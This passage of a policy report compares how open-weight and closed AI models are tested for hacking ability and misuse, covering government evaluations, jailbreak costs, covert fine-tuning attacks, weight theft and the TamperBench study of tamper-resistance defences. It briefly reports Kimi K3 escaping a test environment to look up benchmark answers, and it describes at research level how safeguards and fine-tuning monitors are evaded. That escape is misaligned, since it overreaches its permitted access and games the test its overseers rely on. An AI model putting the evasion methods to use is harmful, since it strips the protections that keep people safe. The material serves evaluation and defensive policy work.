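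This method lets CAISI compare models that took different sets of tests, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model's hacking ability. CAISI's own scores show the limits of that assumption, since Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench but lost 66% to 71% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Kimi K3's place on the scale came from ExploitBench alone, while every other model's came from a wider range of tasks. The institutes gave Kimi K3 a larger margin of error, but this probably doesn't cover the possibility that it is relatively better at other kinds of hacking.

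### Testing with the filters off

The institutes tested the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals and measure the models' full capabilities. This makes their scores comparable with an open-weight model's, since users can run an open-weight model without filters.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment still doesn't compare capability alone, because every model kept its trained refusals. CAISI tested no versions with the refusals removed, so it did not attempt the worst-case estimate that OpenAI made for gpt-oss.

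Refusals probably make little difference to the open-weight models' hacking scores. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, but AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times. If the closed models refused more often because of their training, the true capability gap is larger than the measured one. The same test design would be less reliable in biology, where CAISI found that US models refused sensitive questions more often than GLM-5.2 did. The US models' scores would be too low, making open-weight models seem closer in capability than they are.

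The results also do not show how dangerous each model is in the form available to the public. One closed model averaged 28.5 steps with its filters off, but the public can only use it with them on. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to what anyone with a copy can get, and further training might raise it. The scores alone therefore do not show that the closed products are more dangerous, because an attacker may get less from a more capable model if its filters hold. These capability tests do not measure whether the filters hold.

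CAISI did test safeguards separately in its GLM-5.2 assessment. For these tests, it ran the closed models with the same filters the public gets, and GLM-5.2 with no added filters, as it comes when downloaded. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it readily built exploits when the request did not sound malicious. CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

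A standard for both open and closed models needs test results with filters off and with filters on. Scores with filters off estimate the harm a model could do if its safeguards failed. This matters for closed models too, because some customers get versions with fewer safeguards and thieves might steal the weights. Tests with filters on come closer to measuring the risk from the public product. CAISI's safeguard tests measure that risk only partly, because they mostly count refusals and do not measure how many complete attacks a persistent user could get past the filters.

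### What remained unequal

AISI did little to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. The effect can be more than slight. In CAISI's mathematics tests, a short prompt recommended by Z.ai changed GLM-5.2's results by 5 to 10%, even though it only specified how to lay out the answers. That may not carry over to hacking.

Small differences in the set-up may also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and about 24% in the joint one. CAISI estimated the error on the first score at 0.9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference is small compared with the gap between the open and closed models, but it is more than a third as large as Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

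The testers did not have the same access to every model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it knew exactly which model it was testing. For the closed models, it used cloud services and needed versions with the filters off. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted, but they did not explain the difficulty.

Prices differed even more. At the developers' advertised rates, AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run on the network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

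AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but the price of one Opus run would pay for about 70 runs of V4-Pro. The extra runs would help an attacker if V4-Pro fails for different reasons each time, but hardly at all if it always gets stuck at the same step. These prices are only a rough guide to an attacker's costs, because they exclude the hardware needed to run a private copy. Still, a standard that sets the attacker's budget in dollars could rank these models differently from one that sets it in tokens.

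### Tests since July

In December 2026, AISI published a further comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, in which Moonshot's newer model did about as well as Anthropic's closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models worked inside the same agent program with the same hacking tools. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it through its API. The Kimi model refused nothing, and a successful run cost about $42.

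One of the networks, Doing Life, has antivirus software on every machine and follows basic security guidance. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on this network in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. Ten runs are too few to tell which model is better, or to rule out a large difference between them.

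Moonshot had tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The released model still solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

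AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same, while openly available models had become better at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four months after Mythos 5, and its weights were published a month later. By then closed models had improved again. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has no planned route for the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, again with their safeguards off, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

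Measurements from outside government are roughly consistent with these results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular has recorded so far for an openly available model.

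A steady gap between open and closed models is a poor reason to treat open releases as safe, so a release threshold has to refer to what the model can do. A standard that allowed any open-weight release that stayed five months behind the best closed models would have allowed Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in a few months it would allow an open-weight model that can complete Zero Energy.

### Between the API and the weights

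Moonshot's planned schedule left 11 days in which people could use Kimi K3 but not download it. During that time, outsiders could test the model, defenders could learn what to expect from it, and Moonshot could still add filters, close accounts or postpone the release of the weights.

The joint assessment, published four days before the planned date, found that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (2026) says the weights were released within days. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly did not cover open-weight models. Constantin reports that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then, Moonshot could no longer withdraw the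 released weights.

Eleven days is less time than these assessments usually take to appear. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 results 22 days after the model's release, and took 36 days with an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025. AISI published its Kimi K3.1 Pro results 46 days after the API launch, although Moonshot had promised the weights within 12 days. The institutes assessed Kimi K3 in a week by running only some of their tests. An interval of seven weeks would have been long enough for all four assessments.

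A longer interval would not be enough, because testers who have only API access cannot remove a model's refusals or train it to be more dangerous. The developer would also have to give them the weights early, or make these changes and run the tests itself, then let them check the results.

Closed models pose a different access problem because only the developer can provide a version with the filters off. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not give AISI access to new models. AISI did later test the two Astra models with their safeguards disabled, presumably with OpenAI's help. A government can test any open-weight model once it is public, but by then the results can't prevent the release. Testing a closed model's full capability in time to act on the results is possible only if the company agrees.

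## Models behind an API: jailbreaks, fine-tuning services and stolen weights

Most people who use a model through an API cannot retrain it, so a closed model would fail a fine-tuning test because of a weakness that few of its users can exploit. The best way to compare open and closed models is to test both against an attacker with the same money, skill and time, who can use whatever access each form of release gives. An attacker targeting a closed model could use an ordinary account or a fine-tuning service, and a few well-equipped groups might also steal the weights.

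### Jailbreaks

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a closed model. Universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, matter most for severe harm because building a weapon or breaking into a network takes a long series of questions. The UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, which supports OpenAI's use of a helpful-only o3 to stand in for a jailbroken model.

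Since every system fails eventually, the institute measures how long its experts need to defeat each one. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons. The experts defeated the first in ten minutes because an attack that was already public worked on it, but they needed more than seven hours and a new attack to defeat the second. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives similar comparisons between subjects and between companies.

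In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much money an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four closed models. The estimate assumes that the attacker has this toolkit.

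| Comparison | Least effort | Most effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biology requests (UK AI Security Institute) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request (Davies) | 10 minutes for other harms | 5 hours for biology |
| Recent models from different companies (Davies) | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Four closed models, July 2026 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*) | $58 | over $14,000 |

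A jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every field FAR.AI tested cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. A jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,000 to find one this way.

These differences show that a standard shouldn't give a model much credit merely for being closed. The institute could defeat some closed models about as quickly as open-weight ones, which took it very little time. More capable models don't necessarily resist attack better, either. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' spending on filters and special training, which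 they have concentrated on biology.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on the attacker. A novice would need far longer than the institute's experts to invent an attack, but could copy a published one in minutes. The dollar figures assume an attacker who makes little effort and already has FAR.AI's toolkit, but for some models, expert work multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), by Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Sol was one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's tests.

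Neither measure shows how much harm a successful attacker could do. The institute points out that a model may comply with a harmful request and still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice can't use.

### Harmful work in harmless-looking parts

Some attackers don't need a jailbreak, because much of the work in a cyberattack or a laboratory project looks ordinary one step at a time. A model may help with every step without receiving a request it should refuse. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) discusses such "diffuse threats", in which many individually harmless actions add up to serious harm. It concludes that these threats favour the attacker, because finding them requires expensive auditing and tends to produce false alarms.

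A filter that checks one exchange at a time will miss this kind of misuse. A developer that keeps records for each account has a better chance of catching it because it can review weeks of requests together, but a user can divide the work among several accounts or companies. Hacking is especially hard to police because people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

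Counting refusals also misses the problem. A more useful test would give testers an entire project, with the filters and account monitoring switched on, and measure how much of it they complete. Dividing the project and combining the results requires knowledge of the subject, so this route is more useful to a competent hacker than to the novice usually assumed in biology thresholds.

Splitting the work may be the easiest way to misuse a closed model with strong jailbreak defences, but it is unnecessary for anyone with a downloaded model.

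### Fine-tuning services

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2024), concluded in a policy brief that closed models with such a service are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile". It reported that researchers had removed many of a model's safeguards through OpenAI's service with ten harmful examples, at a cost of $0.20.

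Providers now check training data for openly harmful examples. Microsoft screens the data on its Azure service and stops the job if any content exceeds a set severity level. It then tests the fine-tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can use it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes tests on all fine-tuned models.

Determined attackers can get past such checks. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) produced a version of GPT-4 that followed harmful instructions 99% of the time, and data inspection, safety tests and filters all failed to detect the attack. They doubted that anyone could secure a fine-tuning service against sophisticated attackers.

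Davies and colleagues then showed that the weakness is more general. A provider that judges each training example and each later exchange separately cannot reliably stop misuse, however good its judgments are, because every item can be harmless by itself. In their tests on OpenAI's service, the fine-tuned models correctly answered nearly all of a set of harmful multiple-choice questions, and the researchers' extra monitors seldom detected the misuse. The researchers did not test long written answers, and they don't consider their attack the most practical one. Their conclusion applies only to checks on separate items, so a provider may do better by examining the whole job.

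*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI agent that investigates fine-tuning jobs and gives each one a risk score. The agent had access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. The test covered eight attacks from earlier research, all of which could get past ordinary screening, and five harmless jobs. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks when the researchers set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms. It caught 23.1% when it could only read the data, and 19.4% when it could only run a standard safety test on the fine-tuned model.

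This is a real improvement, but it would leave a provider with a lot to review. If 100 out of 100,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to examine around 19 flagged jobs for every attack they found. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only five harmless jobs, each audited 20 times.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It announced restrictions in May 2026, and customers cannot start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a forum post that quotes the company's notice, says existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. The customer who posted it guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, and the quoted text does not mention misuse. Tessl, a software company, reports that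 business customers can still fine-tune Gemini models through Google and Claude models through Amazon.

If a provider offers a fine-tuning service, testers should attack the model through it with the provider's checks running. Stanford HAI's comparison of such services with open models is right about how easily an attacker can remove refusals, but it understates how much control the provider keeps. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes, a provider can detect an attack through its service and cut off access to the resulting model.

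### Copied abilities and stolen weights

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. An outsider can do the same with answers collected through an API, and the resulting model has none of the original developer's filters or monitoring. The questions may all be harmless. For example, an outsider who wants a model that is better at hacking can collect solutions to ordinary programming problems.

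The student model usually falls short of its teacher and improves mainly in areas its training examples cover. OpenAI gained little by training gpt-oss on another model's solutions to hacking challenges, but one attempt is weak evidence of what a company could achieve with millions of answers. Companies forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers and watch for accounts that collect answers in bulk, but a collector can spread the requests over many accounts.

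Pre-release tests rarely cover distillation. A developer could estimate the risk by training a good open-weight model on a realistic number of its closed model's answers and measuring how much more dangerous the open model becomes. If the increase is large, filters on the closed model offer only temporary protection, because the same dangerous abilities will soon be available without them.

A thief who copies the weights gets much more than a student model. The thief can do everything that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can, including fine-tuning, and could publish the files for others.

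*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses how well companies protect their weights. Anthropic describes itself as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including organised criminals and corporate spies. Anthropic's standard doesn't cover some insiders, such as certain employees with access to sensitive systems. The post argues that the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND is appropriate for current models, although only the fifth would give assurance of safety. It also argues that a company shouldn't adopt the fifth level alone while less careful rivals move faster.

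Testing a closed model for the risk of theft means assessing the company's security to estimate who could steal the weights, and fine-tuning the model maliciously, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to find out what a thief could do with them. If the retrained model stays below the capability threshold, theft adds little risk of the harm that threshold covers. If it crosses the threshold, the decision to release or even keep the model depends heavily on the company's security.

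### Tampering tests for closed models

The same fine-tuning test can help a developer judge how well a closed model will resist jailbreaks. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and they may miss the jailbreak that causes trouble after release. Engineers deal with a similar problem by testing a structure under a heavier load than it should ever have to carry. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined whether tampering with an AI model could serve the same purpose.

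They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used eight methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that used only prompts and six that changed the weights or the model's internal activity.

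The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would give about 25%. Two of the unlearning methods badly damaged the model's ability to write. The best versions from the other six had these scores:

| Condition | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| After unlearning | 24–32% |
| After the most effective prompt attack | 28–39% |
| After the most effective tampering attack | 57–71% |

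Testing with prompts alone would have suggested that the knowledge was mostly gone. Fine-tuning recovered much of it within 16 training steps, and sometimes a large part in a single step.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 model versions. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute then added a prompt attack whose details they kept from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. So if the developer of a closed model fine-tunes it and still can't get a dangerous ability out of it, an unfamiliar prompt probably won't either.

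Some gentler kinds of tampering, such as training on harmless text and removing some of the weights, better predicted which models would be most vulnerable to prompt attacks. Che and colleagues also tried to predict how successful the worst prompt attack would be from the results of four other attacks. The predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and at 0.83 when the four could include tampering.

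They repeated the comparison with nine versions of the Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show clearly whether the ones that resisted tampering also resisted prompts.

All 65 models came from the same small model, and many were successive stages of the same training, so the figure of 64 out of 65 does not mean the method will work for 98% of new models. A much larger model that reasons at length and uses tools may behave differently. A multiple-choice test also measures what a model knows, so a short round of fine-tuning may recover facts without showing how well the model could carry out a long project. The institute's secret attack did better in five cases, so the result is a cautious estimate, and some prompts may still exceed it.

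The inference is also one-sided, because fine-tuning tests only the model and not the filters and account bans around a closed product. If a retrained copy can do something dangerous, an API customer may still be unable to get the product to do it, but the developer is then relying on its safeguards and has to test them thoroughly. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies were in this position in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards.

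*Mind the Mitigation Gap* gives another reason to test safeguards even when a model does badly without them. The model may look safe only because it isn't very capable, in which case its safeguards may be too weak for its successor.

### Monitoring, bans and patches

Most jailbreak tests measure how hard it is to succeed once, but a company that monitors customer accounts can also make it harder to keep trying. FAR.AI sent hundreds of thousands of prompts to find its jailbreaks, and a customer who did the same would risk losing their account long before finishing. Jailbreaking a model may therefore be harder than FAR.AI's figures suggest, unless the attacker can use a jailbreak someone else has already found.

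OpenAI may block individual users over suspicious biology or chemistry activity, including people who reach its models through another company's product. That company can also lose its access after repeated violations. But OpenAI warns its customers that blocking a user works only if the customer can stop that user from opening a new account.

Suppose the auditing agent for fine-tuning jobs catches 56% of malicious jobs, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. An attacker who is permanently banned when first caught has a 44% chance of success, while one who can open new accounts and try three times has an 82% chance. The detection rate alone doesn't capture this difference, so testers also need to find out how easily someone can return after a ban.

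Patches limit how long a jailbreak works, and Anthropic had a patch in place when it restored Fable 5 after 19 days. However, a patch can't undo help the model has already given, and a developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that developers often make jailbreaks hard to report. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with dedicated reporting channels, and their programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons required researchers to sign confidentiality agreements. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks that anyone can use without signing a confidentiality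 agreement and, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has published a scale for rating their severity.

A standard can reasonably give closed models credit for these controls, but only where the developer uses them. It could require the developer to show that it responds to reports, how quickly it has fixed past jailbreaks, and how many jailbreak attempts its monitoring detects. A closed model whose developer ignores reports has little advantage over an open one in this respect, although the developer could still withdraw the closed model.

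### The same budget or the access each release gives

To match attackers, a standard needs to give testers both the same budget for each form of release and the access that release would really offer. To see why, suppose a model can carry out serious attacks on company networks once its safeguards are removed, and its developer is considering four releases: published weights, a badly defended API, a well-defended API, and the well-defended API with a fine-tuning service. A release fails if testers can get most of that hacking ability out of the model.

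A $5,000 budget doesn't determine what access the testers get. If the developer gives them the weights for every release, they can remove the refusals for a few hundred dollars, and all four releases fail. This is a good test of what someone who stole the weights could do, but it ignores every protection that API customers would face.

Testers with real access still need a rule for when to stop. Given unlimited time, they will probably defeat all four, since the UK AI Security Institute has defeated every system it has tested. The time they take helps rank the releases but isn't enough to determine which ones are acceptable.

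With both limits, the results differ. The prices for the two ordinary APIs below come from FAR.AI's tests of the weakest and strongest models.

| Release | $5,000, with weights supplied | Real access, no limit on effort | $5,000 and real access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Badly defended API | Fails | Fails | Fails, after about $58 |
| Well-defended API | Fails | Probably fails in the end | Passes, since a jailbreak would cost over $14,000 |
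| The same API with fine-tuning | Fails | Probably fails | Depends on whether the checks catch the job |

The combined test is the fairest of the three, but its result depends on the budget. At $20,000, the well-defended API might fail too. Whoever writes the standard should therefore set the budget before testing, based on who is likely to attempt the harm and how bad it would be.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget when it tested gpt-oss. Against a closed model, the same attacker could spend at least 70 times FAR.AI's $14,000 on jailbreaks, hire experts to find new ones, or pay an insider for the weights. A developer is using two different standards if it tests its open models against this attacker but its closed models against a hobbyist with a list of known jailbreaks. At the larger budget, the closed model's test has to include theft of the weights, and its result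 should account for how long a successful jailbreak would last before the developer noticed and fixed it.

Testers should also repeat their tests when access changes. Scores from an ordinary API no longer describe the release if the developer later adds fine-tuning or gives some customers a version with fewer filters. The developer can avoid repeating every test by limiting the new access to a small group and testing what that group could do.

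## TamperBench: whether tamper resistance can decide a release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer rely on filters or account bans, but it can still try to train the model to keep refusing harmful requests after others train it further. If this worked, a standard could make it a condition for release. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences, but each team has tended to test its own with different attacks and scores. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) runs the same attacks on many models and scores them the same way, which makes it a good candidate for a test that a standard could adopt.

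### How the benchmark works

The main experiment covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence.

Each model faced nine kinds of tampering. Two represent accidents, in which someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data. One of these adjusts all the weights, and the other uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and needs less computing power. Two more apply the same methods to harmful data, and a fifth trains on harmful data in several languages. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply with harmful requests when they are combined with a jailbreak. The ninth alters the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing the weights.

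A fine-tuning attack can fail because the attacker chose poor settings, such as too high a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, about 7,500 runs in all. A search program used the results of earlier runs to choose the next combination.

TamperBench measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which another AI model grades answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are. It measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For each attack, it reported the highest harmfulness score among the runs in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10% of its original value. A model that began with 45% of the answers right, for example,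 still had to get at least 40.5% right.

Without this rule, the search would favour attacks that wreck the model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% and not far above what guessing would give. It complied readily with harmful requests, but it would have been little use to anyone planning serious harm. Some defences work by making a model useless once someone trains it on harmful data, and without the rule, a score based only on compliance would count them as failures even when they worked.

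The 10% limit is a matter of judgment. With a limit of 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models, and an attacker who needs only one narrow skill might accept an even larger loss. MMLU-Pro seems a reasonable stand-in for general ability, since when its scores fell by at least 10%, scores on four other tests did too in 79–89% of cases. But the rule compares an attacked model with the same model just before the attack, so it doesn't count any ability the model lost when its developer added the defence.

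### Results for undefended models

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 within the 10% limit. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective method was a form of jailbreak-tuning whose prompts create a conflict between the model's instruction to be helpful and its training to refuse. It produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it adjusted all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker hardly needs a special method.

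Most leading open-weight models are far larger than these. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on two bigger models, with 30 combinations of settings for each attack. The LoRA attack used only 64 harmful examples.

| Attack | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on harmful data | Qwen3-8B: 0.81 | Qwen3-32B: 0.86 |
| LoRA on harmful data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 0.83 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct: 0.93 |
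| Jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3-8B: 0.89 | Qwen3-32B: 0.88 |

Larger models were no more resistant to tampering in these tests, but results from two models and two attacks are too limited to show whether this holds for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### TAR and other added defences

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is one of the best-known defences that developers can add after a model's main training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, begin with an ordinary safeguard, such as training that scrambles a model's knowledge of weapons. They then simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measure how much protection is left, and adjust the original weights so that the next simulated attack will achieve less. Over many rounds, the training tries to minimise this sum:

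λ₁ × (safety loss after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss on ordinary tasks)

The first part is small if the model still lacks the dangerous knowledge after the attack, and the second is small if the released model remains good at everything else. The two λs set how much weight each part gets.

Tamirisa and colleagues' results depended heavily on how they defined the safety loss. When they rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to increase those errors sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words.

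On TamperBench, TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to about 0.76. It also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score, measured before any attack, from about 0.45 to 0.18. Part of that drop came from wrongly formatted answers, but the score was still only 0.24 when an AI grader ignored the format. Even with this more lenient grading, a developer would lose nearly half of the model's score in exchange for a version that attackers can still make comply with most harmful requests.

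Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves, including TAR, and applied each to three models. Four changed the average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. Another two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' ability scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet harmfulness still averaged at least 0.70. These versions used the default settings from their original papers, which may not have suited the new models. Ordinary training on the same data as CTRL did just as much damage, so the damage may come from the data or settings rather than from CTRL's method.

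Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. It lowered the score of Llama-3-8B less, from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every version of these defences, tuned or not, left the score at 0.82 or higher.

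The weakened attack resembles a company fine-tuning a model on a large harmless dataset with a few bad examples in it, or a customer hiding harmful examples in the data they send to a fine-tuning service. Someone who has downloaded the model has no reason to dilute the harmful data or stop after 64 steps.

### How claims shrink under outside testing

TamperBench fits a pattern already visible in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise. RepNoise pushes a model's internal response to harmful requests towards random noise. Qi and colleagues mostly used the kinds of attack that the two defences were supposed to withstand.

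Qi and colleagues tested a TAR model that had lost its knowledge of hazardous biology and scored about 25% on a four-choice test, the same as guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two fine-tuning attacks failed completely and a third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random numbers that determine details such as the order of the training data. The best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the original model's score. The best run is the relevant result because an attacker can repeat an attack until it works.

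Qi and colleagues also found that some attack runs failed because TAR made the first few training steps so unstable that they damaged the model. An attack that began more gently avoided the problem. Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to train away a similar weakness. The model even recovered most of the lost knowledge when Qi and colleagues trained it on text that TAR was meant to leave alone, so TAR had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

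TAR's developers also made the defence look stronger by averaging their results over 28 simulated attackers. Twenty of these fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely defeated the defence, so the average barely reflected the method a real attacker would choose.

The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to 5,000 training steps. The current version claims "hundreds of steps" and gives 500 as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker. Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field, where developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testing finds that the best defences resist several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, because a training step usually processes a batch of examples.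 In batches of 32, 10,000 examples take 313 steps. The change in TAR's claim is clearer evidence because both figures are in steps.

Defences can also fail because the attacker keeps fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model with three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. Repeating this at three learning rates gave 72 runs. In every run, the model's harmfulness score on the StrongREJECT scale was higher at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

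The researchers attribute this to a weakness they found in all 15 defences they surveyed. Each prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes to the weights or trains for a few steps, but nothing enforces that limit after release. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on one model, Zephyr, but the defended model started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the original. Each run was also a single attempt with one dataset, so a better attack might have defeated VAA too.

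Some attackers may not need to train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning raised attack success rates against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences assume that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour, but models have already learned a good deal from their original training.

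### Why removing information is no guarantee

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) proves that showing the dangerous information is gone from a model is not enough to prove that the model is tamper-resistant.

They measured information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. A certificate, in their sense, would use this measurement to guarantee that an attacker needs at least a certain number of training steps. The guarantee would have to hold for every model with the same measurement, so one counterexample is enough to disprove it.

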